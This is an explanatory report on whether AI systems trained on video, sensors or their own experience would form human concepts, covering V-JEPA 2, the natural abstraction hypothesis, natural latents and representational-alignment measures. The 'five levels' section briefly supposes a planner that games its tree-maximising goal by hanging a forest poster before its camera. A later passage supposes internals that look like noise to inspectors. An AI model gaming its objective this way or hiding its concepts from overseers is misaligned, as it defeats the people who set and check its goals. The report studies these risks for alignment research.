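# Whether AI systems trained on video and sensory data would share human concepts

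## The systems in question and what sharing a concept means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Several companies and research groups are now building perception-trained systems, which learn mainly from video, other sensor data or the results of their own actions, with little or no text. It is an open question whether these systems would end up with the concepts that people use, and the answer may well differ between systems.

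A concept is a way of grouping situations that a mind or a system uses to predict, decide or describe. The concept "tree", for example, groups an oak, a palm and a leafless birch together but leaves out a telegraph pole. Anyone who has the concept can guess that a tree will be in the same place tomorrow, that it grows and that it can burn. Other groupings would serve other purposes. An apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to an oak, so a learner that sorted plants only by ancestry would have no use for the concept "tree".

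### Text arrives already sorted

A language model learns by predicting the next word. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program changes the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over an enormous body of text. In a second phase, which Kahn (2026) explains in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, people rate the model's answers, sometimes with only a thumbs up or thumbs down, and further training makes the answers they liked more common.

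This material contains human concepts because its writers had sorted things into categories. Whoever wrote "she leaned her bicycle against the tree" had already decided what counts as a tree. The network repeatedly receives the word "tree" near words such as "bark" and "shade". To predict words well, it needs a representation of "tree" (the list of numbers by which a network encodes an input at some layer) that works roughly as the word does in human use. The match need not be exact, and a language model can also form groupings that no word names, but it starts from human categories.

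Camera images do not come divided into objects. One colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608 numbers, and none of them marks where a tree stops and the sky starts. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as saying that language models learn "the statistical structure of text", while world models learn that of "space and time". A world model is the part of a system that predicts how the system's surroundings will change, whether or not the system acts.

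The term "world model" does not cleanly separate systems trained on video from language models. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that a language model in a way "already has a very good world model", but that nobody quite understands it. The two kinds of system differ in where their groupings come from. Text already contains groupings, whereas a system trained on raw video has to form them through its training task, unless the world is structured so that many kinds of learner would arrive at the same summaries anyway, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims. The three main training tasks tend to produce different groupings.

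### Generating pixels

The most direct way to learn from video is to learn to produce it. In diffusion, the common method, engineers add random noise to a real clip. The network receives the noisy clip, often with some clean earlier frames, and is trained to estimate the noise. To make a new video, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Nvidia's Cosmos, a generator of this type, learned from 20 million hours of video. It works on a compressed code of the video instead of the raw pixels, but a decoder turns the code back into a picture, so the network still has to get the picture right.

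A network trained to generate images is penalized for errors anywhere in the frame. A crown of leaves moving in the wind contributes more to the penalty than the trunk because it fills more of the frame, although nobody could predict where each leaf will be and hardly anybody would want to know. Learning how branches join a trunk still helps the network draw better trees, but a good drawing can also come from shallower regularities. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief that Li co-wrote, point out that such generators aim at plausibility and that a convincing image need not rest on stable geometry. Scientific American gives an example in which a dog runs behind a love seat, its collar disappears, and the love seat has become a sofa when the camera pans back. A system that fails this way can draw a collar but doesn't represent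 it as an object that continues to exist. Newer systems keep a scene consistent for longer.

### Latent prediction

Latent prediction trains a network to predict the representation of missing or future video instead of its pixels. The best-documented large example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built at Meta. Training goes like this. The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels on a side, and drops many of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into representations. A second, smaller network, the predictor, takes these together with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the representations that the missing blocks would have had. A copy of the encoder, which processes the whole clip, supplies the right answers. Written out, training minimises

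‖ P(m, E(x)) − E′(y) ‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y the full clip, E the encoder, P the predictor, m the position markers and E′ the copy that supplies the answers. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences, which the program counts only over the missing blocks.

In this set-up, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every clip the same list of numbers, but the network would learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues guard against it by making E′ a slow-moving average of the encoder's past states and never adjusting E′ directly to make the prediction easier.

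The method is attractive because the encoder can leave things out. Assran and colleagues contrast the path of a moving object, which is predictable and worth encoding, with the exact position of each leaf on a tree, which a model trained to predict pixels must also predict. Leaving out the leaves seems closer to how people see a tree, but the match is only partial, because what is predictable is not the same as what people care about. V-JEPA 2 learned from clips of at most 64 frames, about 16 seconds. A healthy beech and a rotten one behave much alike over that time, so the training task does little to make the model distinguish them, though the difference matters to someone about to park a car underneath.

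V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video without captions or other text, and its largest encoder has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It is as close to a text-free system as anyone has documented at this scale, but human concepts still shaped its training data. People filmed the videos and chose subjects that interested them. From the largest source, a collection of general YouTube video, Assran and colleagues selected scenes that resembled those in four smaller datasets, which researchers had built around named human activities such as cooking. A quarter of the training samples were still photographs from ImageNet, which its makers assembled to illustrate nouns.

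A mid-sized model trained with selected YouTube scenes averaged 1.4 percentage points higher accuracy on six tests of human categories than one trained with unselected scenes. Three of the six tests came from datasets that had also guided the selection. The gain therefore partly reflects a closer match to those human labels, which makes it harder to cite V-JEPA 2 as a model that learned without human sorting.

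Assran and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model only after this training, so that the combined system could answer questions about videos. In a separate step, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with the arm's movements as an extra input. The resulting model predicts the effects of an action, and they could use it to plan the arm's movements towards a goal given as an image.

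### Learning from an agent's own experience

Reinforcement learning does not need recorded data. An agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The training program then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the loop repeats. The goal is to maximise the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. People choose the reward and, in most cases, build the environment too.

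Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the next generation of agents will gain most of its ability from experience and reach superhuman levels by doing so. They define experience as "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). The agent can also learn a world model from this data. DreamerV3, for example, improves its behaviour by trying out imagined futures inside a model it has learned (Scientific American).

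Reinforcement learning favours distinctions that affect the reward. A drone rewarded for crossing a wood without a collision needs to detect tall rigid things, and it can put trees and lamp posts in one category with no loss. If the same drone is rewarded for finding ripe fruit, it can ignore lamp posts, and for most of the year it can ignore apple trees too. Reinforcement learning therefore gives weaker grounds than video prediction for expecting a general-purpose concept like "tree", unless the environment is rich and the tasks are many. The board games that made the method famous show how far it can depart from human habits. Kahn reports that human players have called the chess of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, "alien", and that its odd moves often turned out to be brilliant.

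### Who is building them, and how much text is left

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he raised a reported $1 billion on the claim that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a young child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. AMI Labs argues for the latent route on its website, saying that generative methods, which did so well on language, "do not work well" on sensor data because that data is continuous, noisy and largely unpredictable. The company wants models that learn abstract representations instead.

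World Labs, the San Francisco company that Li founded, did use text to train its world model, Atlas. The model generates images and up to a minute of video, and builds 3D scenes from a few photographs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the company pretrained it from scratch on text, images, video and 3D together. Atlas can draw a picture from a written description, which means that its training tied human words to images. So although Atlas is called a world model, it did not learn from perception alone, and the word "tree" helped to shape whatever concept of a tree it has.

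David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero, has the boldest plan. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) is also a backer. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for the investor Sequoia, summarizes the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." Silver argues that human knowledge limits language models, since human raters would mark down a brilliant move that looks like a mistake. Ineffable is the hard case for this report because some departure from human concepts is part of its aim. Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and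 How to Start It Again* describes the lab's goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us".

These are all investors' or founders' accounts of their plans, and only Atlas and V-JEPA 2 are finished systems that anyone has described in detail. Zhang and colleagues judge that building a general-purpose world model, one that could support reliable planning across varied real settings, is still an open research problem. They say the scarcest input is records of actions and their outcomes, because nobody can scrape those from the web.

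Language-based models control robots too. Robot trials compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a vision-language-action model. Such models learn to turn camera images and written instructions into movements, though in these trials Octo worked from goal images. It controlled the same kind of arm and did well at simple reaching.

A successor to the language model that learns from perception alone is therefore a proposal, and the main line of development still relies on text. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay from Google DeepMind, lists a change of technological paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, better coordination among agents and AI that improves itself. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the leading laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. It also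 puts the chance of an advance as big as the language model at 25% within about three years, based only on the time since the last one. Even that rough estimate makes it worth settling early whether such systems would share human concepts. Meanwhile, the systems people will have to judge mostly learn from a mixture of text and other data, so it is useful to ask how much text went in, who chose the video and who wrote the reward.

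### Five levels of agreement

"The system has our concept of a tree" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. The list below orders these meanings from the weakest claim to the strongest. The ordering is this report's own, not an established scale.

1. Same sorting. The system divides cases as people do. From a thousand photographs it puts the trees in one group and leaves the shrubs, poles and cacti outside. A system without words can do this as well, if researchers look at which pictures fall together in its representation.
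2. Same similarities. The system treats as alike what people find alike, which is what representational alignment measures. An oak lies close to a beech, further from a palm, and further still from a flagpole.
3. Readable. Researchers can read the concept from the system's representation. They train a probe, a small model that takes the representation as its input, and it reports correctly whether there is a tree in the scene.
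4. Used. The system's own predictions or choices depend on the concept. If researchers alter the part of the representation that encodes the tree, a delivery robot stops planning a path around the trunk.
5. Robust. The agreement survives optimisation pressure, that is, a search for the inputs or plans that score highest on some measure. Give a planner the goal of having as many trees as possible, and it plants trees. A planner whose concept fails here may hang a poster of a forest in front of its own camera.

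A system can meet one level of concept sharing without meeting the levels next to it. It might sort a thousand photographs perfectly by the patch of sky behind the crown, then fail on a tree in front of a wall. It might encode "tree" in a form that any probe can detect, but never use it. Much of the available evidence concerns the middle levels, as V-JEPA 2 shows. A probe trained on its frozen encoder named the action correctly in 77.3% of clips from Something-Something v2, a standard test of short videos in which people handle objects. That is good evidence that the distinctions can be read from the encoder, but it doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 uses them when it predicts, or what a determined search would find.

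The level a system reaches determines what people can safely do with it. Somebody who tells a forestry robot to protect the trees needs it to have a robust concept, because it will search for plans that score well on whatever concept it has in place of the human one. An inspector who reads the robot's internals to find out what it is about to cut needs a concept that is readable and that the robot also uses to choose its actions. If the concept is only readable, the inspector gets an accurate description of the scene but doesn't learn what the robot will cut. A trainer who corrects the robot for felling an old pine relies on shared similarities, because the correction should carry over to the old oak next to the pine and not to everything filmed on a sunny afternoon.

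## Why different learners might form the same concepts

If a forestry robot trained on raw video without human labels groups oaks with birches but not with telegraph poles, something other than labels must explain the grouping. One possible explanation is the world itself. Trees stay put, block the way and cast shade no matter who is watching, so keeping track of them may be the easiest way for any learner to predict what happens in a wood.

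John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), built this thought into the natural abstraction hypothesis. By an abstraction he means a short summary of something complicated, which keeps the information needed for certain predictions and drops the rest. The statement in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* contains three claims, which usually go by these names:

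1. Abstractability. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it.
2. Human-compatibility. These small summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence. Many kinds of mind and machine learn roughly the same summaries.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. If convergence holds but human-compatibility does not, two video models would share concepts with each other but not with people. None of the claims is about motives, so a robot could know what a tree is and still cut down every tree it finds. The further claim that human values are themselves a natural abstraction is more doubtful.

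### What survives at a distance

The argument for abstractability starts from the observation that little of what happens in one place affects anything elsewhere. A water bottle holds more than 10²³ moving molecules, yet six numbers specify its position and orientation, as Wentworth pointed out in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. Someone across the room can predict what the bottle will do using those six numbers, plus a few more for the lid.

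The rest gets lost because every step adds noise. If people whisper a yes-or-no message down a line and each person mishears it one time in ten, the message is right 90% of the time after one whisper, 66% after five and 55% after ten, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Wentworth's telephone theorem makes this general. Draw nested shells around an object, so that anything inside can affect the outside only by passing through each shell in turn. Write M₁ for the state of the innermost shell, M₂ for the next, and I(M₁; Mₙ) for the information that shell n carries about the innermost one. Then

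I(M₁; M₂) ≥ I(M₁; M₃) ≥ I(M₁; M₄) ≥ … ≥ 0

because no shell can contain information about M₁ that the shell before it lacked. A quantity that never rises and cannot go below zero has to level off. From some shell onwards, each one passes on practically everything that is left, so whatever travels a long way must be something that the world copies almost perfectly at each step.

The theorem does not limit how much information survives over distance. In a world without noise, all of it would survive, and there would be no short summary for different learners to converge on. There is good evidence that our world is noisy enough for only a small part to survive, but the theorem does not prove this. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite distance, while most useful concepts apply over shorter distances. For example, the turning speed of a gear matters across a workshop but is undetectable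 from the next galaxy.

The argument extends to learners because different creatures have to predict many of the same things. A mouse running from a cat and a dog chasing the same cat both need to know the cat's position and direction. Neither gains anything from tracking single hairs, whose effects never reach them in a form they could use. Wentworth told AXRP that the same holds for action, since anyone who wants to change distant things has to work through the few channels that reach that far. But when the interviewer asked which agents he expected to converge, he said that the maths did not yet cover that question.

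Wentworth also argued from how young children learn words. A child who sees an apple and hears "apple" once or twice learns the word. By his rough count, a learner that treated every possible way of sorting one-megabyte pictures as equally likely would need about 2 to the power of a million labelled examples. So the child must already have a short list of candidate concepts. That seems right, but it doesn't settle where the list comes from. All children have similar brains, so a list that evolved in humans would explain the speed just as well as one that any learner could get by observing the world.

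### Natural latents

A latent is something that a learner uses in its model of the world but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a room or the bias of a die. Wentworth's later work defines exactly which latents different learners should share. A latent Λ is natural over the pieces X₁, …, Xₙ of some part of the world if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: once Λ is known, the pieces carry no further information about one another.

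P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Redundancy: anyone can work out Λ from any sufficiently large subset S of the pieces.

H(Λ | X_S) ≈ 0

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty that remains, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

A latent can trivially satisfy either condition alone. A complete record of all the pieces satisfies mediation because it leaves nothing more to learn about them, and a constant, such as the number seven, satisfies redundancy because recovering it takes no data. A latent that satisfies both conditions explains everything the pieces have in common and can be found in each one. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at rest. It can be estimated from any fair-sized chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in a chunk some distance away.

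*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter form of redundancy, in which each piece of data alone must determine Λ. One roll of a biased die does not reveal the bias, so the paper groups the rolls. The first 500 rolls form one piece and the next 500 another, and each piece gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. Grouping also resolves a problem that a reader raised in a comment on *natural latents the math*, an earlier write-up of the theory. Average differences between men and women seem to fail the test because nobody can work them out from one man and one woman, but two large samples of people would each reveal them.

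### Nine sensors each

A made-up example illustrates these conditions. There was a 50% chance that it rained on a town last night, and 18 sensors recorded the night. Each sensor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Alice reads nine microphones under the eaves, and Bob reads the other nine sensors, which are cameras pointed at the pavement. Nobody has told either of them about rain. They have only noticed that their own nine readings tend to agree, so each summarizes the night by majority vote.

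Alice's vote is wrong if five or more of her microphones are wrong:

P(error) = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00089

That is about 0.09% of nights, and the same is true for Bob. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they agree on 99.8% of nights. With one sensor each they would agree on 82% of nights, and with three each on about 95%.

Whether it rained is very nearly a natural latent here. Mediation holds exactly, because the sensors' mistakes are independent given the weather. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because nine readings cut the uncertainty about whether it rained from 1 bit to about 0.005 bits.

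Suppose a cat may have sheltered under Alice's fourth microphone. Whether it did is also a yes-or-no fact, and at even odds it carries as many bits of information as whether it rained. But only that microphone recorded any trace of the cat, so Bob can't learn from his cameras whether it was there, however much he trains.

Bob's low error rate depends largely on his cameras making mistakes independently. Suppose that on two nights in a hundred, mist makes all nine cameras report rain when there was none. His error rate rises to about 2%, more than twenty times what it was, and adding cameras will not lower it. If a third learner, Carol, has nine cameras in the same mist, she and Bob will make the same mistakes. They will share a concept, something like "wet-looking pavement", that fits their readings better than rain does. Agreement between two systems with the same sensors is therefore weaker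 evidence than it seems that they agree with people.

### What the 2025 paper proves

Wentworth had left open how one learner's concepts relate to another's, and the 2025 paper addresses part of that question. Wentworth and Lorell again consider two ideal learners, Alice and Bob, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The two make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, so that someone with full access to Bob's model could in principle work out her concept from it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

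The "if" half has a short proof in terms of information, the language that *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses for its own version. Call Alice's latent Λᴬ and Bob's Λᴮ. Alice's can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, and Bob's makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = I(Λᴬ; Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) = 0

The first step holds because the information a variable carries about itself equals its total uncertainty. The inequality holds because a quantity calculated from X₁ and another calculated from X₂ cannot share more information than X₁ and X₂ do. So knowing Bob's latent removes all uncertainty about Alice's.

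For the "only if" half, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since both trivially satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent must be readable from Bob's in both cases, it must be readable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions have small errors. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In the rain example, this margin is about 0.009 bits. The guarantee doesn't cover recovering Bob's latent from Alice's, because Bob's may contain much more information. Each can be translated into the other only if both are natural.

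The theorem rests on several assumptions. The learners must make the same predictions, and the error bounds do not cover learners whose predictions match only roughly. They must also agree on how to split the world into parts, and Bob's latent must account for everything that links those parts. Finally, a natural latent must exist, and many pairs of variables don't have one.

A person and a video model meet these assumptions for some things but not others. Both predict that a beech trunk will be where it was a second ago, but only the person predicts that a rotten trunk will fall next winter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they share a concept of rot.

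Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but do not prove, that real systems will form natural latents. A system that must base its predictions on a limited amount of information should favour the smallest latent that is sufficient, and one that must cope with losing any single input should favour information that is present in every input. Latent prediction seems to have a similar effect, because only information shared by the visible and hidden blocks of a clip can help with the task. A tree trunk runs through dozens of blocks, while the position of one leaf may show up in only one.

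### Same information, unreadable form

The definitions cover how much information a latent carries but not how hard that information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless without the key. Similarly, Bob's model could in principle completely determine Alice's concept but store it in a form that no probe would ever find. Wentworth made much the same point on the AXRP podcast, saying that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave perfectly while everything in between looked like noise.

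People can have the same information and still struggle to understand each other. Traditional Pacific navigators kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island off to one side of their route and following its bearing against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist at all. The navigators and anthropologists could both work out where the canoe was, but understanding each other still took them a great deal of effort.

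Defenders accept the gap in the theory but argue that training should favour simple representations over scrambled ones, because simple ones keep working when the network or the data changes slightly. This is plausible but has not been proved. Even a proof that a system trained on perception shares information with humans would therefore not show that people could read its concepts.

### Who decides what the parts are

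Whether information is redundant depends on which variables describe the world. Physicists can describe a pair of particles by their two positions, or by their centre of mass and the distance between them. If both particles are always on the same side of a wall, either position reveals which side, so the first description contains that information twice. In the second description, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is not redundant.

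Defenders of the theory reply that dividing the world by place and time is the obvious choice, because things affect their neighbours first and an animal's senses do not deliver mixtures of distant places. The centre of mass is still a fair counterexample to any claim that only one description is reasonable. For a video model such as V-JEPA 2, though, the engineers have already chosen the division by deciding how to cut each clip into blocks. The theory applies to those blocks, so changing their size or the length of the clips could change what counts as redundant.

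A broader version of the objection, which appeared in 2026, challenges the gas example itself. To define the entropy of a gas, a physicist divides the possible states of its molecules into cells and counts the cells, and nothing in the molecules determines where the divisions go. Temperature has no single microscopic basis either, since light has a temperature but contains no molecules. So even the main example of natural abstraction depends on choices by an observer of a certain size with certain instruments. On this view, the agreement among today's networks comes from their data. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, at speeds that suit human eyes, and people point them at things that interest people.

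Part of this objection has a good answer. An observer can divide up the states of a gas in any way, but very few divisions are useful. For example, whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even is a well-defined variable, but its value predicts nothing a moment later. The theorem also requires only that two learners predict the same parts of the universe, not that the universe have one privileged description.

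The point about cameras is harder to answer, and it matters more for judging a real system. It slightly strengthens the forecast that models trained on human video will share human concepts, but it changes the reason for it. If such a model has human concepts because people chose what to film, that reason doesn't apply to models trained on data from radar, molecular simulations, or an agent wandering on its own.

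### Different cameras and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis that different learners converge on the same concepts. If two otherwise identical systems view the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, only the first forms the concept "blue". Supporters of the hypothesis would attribute this to the cameras, but the essay gives examples of other differences that also matter. Someone from a remote island who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one, and a tarantula cannot learn Bulgarian history from lectures. If supporters make an exception for each such difference, the hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which is close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

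Learners with the same sensory input may form different concepts if their goals differ. In one example, two programs play on a board of 36 black or white squares, and each can move a cursor and flip the colour of a square. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for a white rim around a black middle. Both have to keep their code short. The first should end up with concepts for the two halves, and the second with concepts for the rim and the middle.

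A commenter who defends the hypothesis replies that learners can form the same concepts without sharing senses or goals. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew, so a learner with different senses would only need more ability to converge. The commenter accepts that capable systems with different goals and no shared concepts would count against the hypothesis, but only if their goals call for general ability, which flipping 36 squares does not. On this account, the world has a fixed set of separate concepts. A weak or narrow learner uses a few of them, and a capable one needs nearly all, because doing without them would take absurd amounts of computing, such as simulating every particle. Nobody should find a smooth range of concepts that each differ slightly from "tree".

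Another commenter has the two programs play each other on the same board. The program whose goal depends on the halves then has to learn about the rim to predict its opponent.

The reply that a system is "not yet capable enough" makes the hypothesis clearer, but it can excuse almost any failure, so the hypothesis predicts little about current systems. A drone that treats trees and lamp posts as one kind of obstacle wouldn't refute the hypothesis, but its owner also couldn't rely on the hypothesis to predict whether the drone shares human concepts.

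### Natural or only convergent

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that different learners often form similar concepts but disputes the reason. It argues that they do so when they have similar data, limits and tasks, and that the similarity may break down when one of these changes. The essay compares this to sharks and dolphins, which look alike because both had to swim fast through water, not because animals have one natural shape. Their shape also depends on the backbone they both inherited. Squid hunt in the same sea without a backbone and look quite different.

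Every learner uses energy to compute, so every learner benefits from short descriptions. A full description of an apple would need something like 10²⁵ variables, but treating it as one object with a position and a speed removes the need to track nearly all of them. The essay therefore predicts that even aliens would have concepts of arithmetic and solid objects. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably also have concepts of containers and paths, but they would learn the concepts of chairs, money and promises only by studying us.

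An image classifier may name apples in ordinary photographs as reliably as a person does. But if someone finds the tiny change to the pixels that most alters its answer, it confidently reports a toaster where people still see an apple. Its concept of an apple matches the human one on ordinary photographs but not on altered ones. Training on several resolutions of each picture at once brought the classifier's concepts much closer to human ones, which suggests that the match depends on how engineers build the classifier as well as on what is in the pictures.

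| What changes | If the concept is natural | If it is only convergent |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors | A capable learner still finds it | Other sensors may lead to other concepts |
| The goal | The learner selects from the same menu | The menu itself may differ |
| The network's design or training | Little effect on capable systems | Possibly a large effect |
| A hard search for extreme cases | Agreement holds | Agreement may break |

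A commenter on the essay argues that the gap is smaller than this, because the pressures to predict well and to save time and memory are nearly universal, so a concept that depends only on them is natural in every sense that matters. That may be true for solid objects. But the classifiers were under both pressures, and their label for an apple could still change to "toaster".

Both views predict ordinary agreement, as well as most of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks grow more alike as they improve. Only evidence from the robust level of agreement, or from learners that differ in several ways at once, can distinguish the two views.

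### Other senses, other animals

People blind from birth are the closest living equivalent to the black-and-white camera. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana. Yet both groups thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and they gave similar reasons. The blind adults understood how colour works despite missing the detail. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly says that deaf-blind people, some of whom follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, come to use the same concepts as everyone else.

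This is good evidence that people can have a concept without the sense that seems to define it. But because these people had human brains and had talked with sighted and hearing people for years, it is only weak evidence that experience of the world is enough to form the concept. They learned their colour concepts largely as a language model does, from words that other people had already sorted into categories.

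Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed in 1964 that pigeons could learn to peck at photographs with people in them. In 1976, with Patricia Cable, they did the same with trees, and the birds went on to sort photographs they had never seen. So a small brain without language can learn to group trees roughly as people do. But the experimenters chose the category and rewarded correct answers with food, so the results don't show that pigeons would form the concept unprompted. Pigeons are also our distant relatives, have eyes on the same general plan, and have long lived among trees, which may make them more likely than an AI system to group trees as we do.

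## Comparing how the system and people group things

Researchers can see almost directly which pictures a network treats as alike. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and they check which lists are close together. The pigeon experiments needed food rewards because nobody can get this information directly from a pigeon's brain.

AI systems represent things as lists of numbers, but we have no such lists for people, so a direct comparison needs a very large number of human judgements about which things are alike. Much of the research has taken the easier approach of comparing vision systems with language models, which learned human categories from text. Both approaches test whether two systems group things in similar ways, but not whether a system uses its groupings when it acts.

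### Counting shared neighbours

The usual measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take n video clips, each with a caption. A video system encodes the clips and a language model encodes the captions. For each clip, list the k clips that lie closest to it in the video system's representation. For its caption, list the k captions that lie closest in the language model's representation. Then count how many items appear in both lists, divide by k, and average over all items:

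s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

Aₖ(i) and Bₖ(i) are the two lists for item i, and the vertical bars give the number of items they have in common. The score is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both systems and 0 if no item has any of the same neighbours in both.

Here is a made-up case with six items and k = 2.

| Item | Closest in the video system | Closest in the language model | Share in common |
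|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | beech, cactus | beech, palm | 0.5 |
| Beech | oak, palm | oak, palm | 1 |
| Palm | lamp post, flagpole | oak, beech | 0 |
| Lamp post | flagpole, palm | flagpole, oak | 0.5 |
| Flagpole | lamp post, palm | lamp post, palm | 1 |
| Cactus | palm, lamp post | palm, oak | 0.5 |

The average is 3.5 / 6, or 0.58, but unrelated systems would score 0.40 on average, because each item has only five possible neighbours and each list names two of them. For lists of k neighbours in a collection of n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1), or about k/n when n is large. With the common choice of k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.0098. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by 1 minus the chance level rescales the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1: (3.5/6 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.31.

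The example is also limited by its small collection. The oak is a neighbour of the lamp post in the language model only because the collection contains nothing closer, such as a traffic light. Two systems can share neighbours in a small collection simply because it has no closer matches for either of them.

### Counting every pair

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes in all the similarities and not only the closest few. Each system gives a table with one row and one column per item, and each entry is the similarity between two items. Call the tables K and L, and write K̄ and L̄ for the tables after subtracting the row and column averages. Then

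CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

CKA works much like a correlation between the two tables, and it equals 1 when they match up to scale. It depends on the exact distances between all items, even those as different as an oak and an aeroplane, whereas the neighbour score depends only on which items come nearest. Rotating a whole representation, as one might turn a map, changes neither measure, so two systems can score highly even though their raw numbers look nothing alike.

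### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses the neighbour score to argue that networks are converging on one representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. Huh, Cheung and colleagues chose this score partly because it may not matter exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They had also found only a very weak trend in early attempts with CKA.

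Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that succeeded at more of 19 standard classification tasks resembled one another more, while the weak ones varied. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, scoring each pair of models by the average share of an item's 10 nearest neighbours that both had in common. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. The scores reached about 0.16, which is about 16 times chance but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

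They expect convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, because larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and because training favours simple solutions. For one family of learners they also derive what the networks should converge to. A contrastive learner has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. At its best, the similarity it gives to observations a and b is

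sim(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

If bark appears in 1% of all shots but in 20% of shots near a shot of leaves, the logarithm of the ratio is log 20, or about 3.0. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one sentence, images occur together as often as the matching sentences do, so a learner trained on images and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities.

Real data don't satisfy this assumption. Thousands of photographs fit the caption "a tree in a field", and no photograph captures the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. The derivation also doesn't cover V-JEPA 2, which is trained by latent prediction, not a contrastive task.

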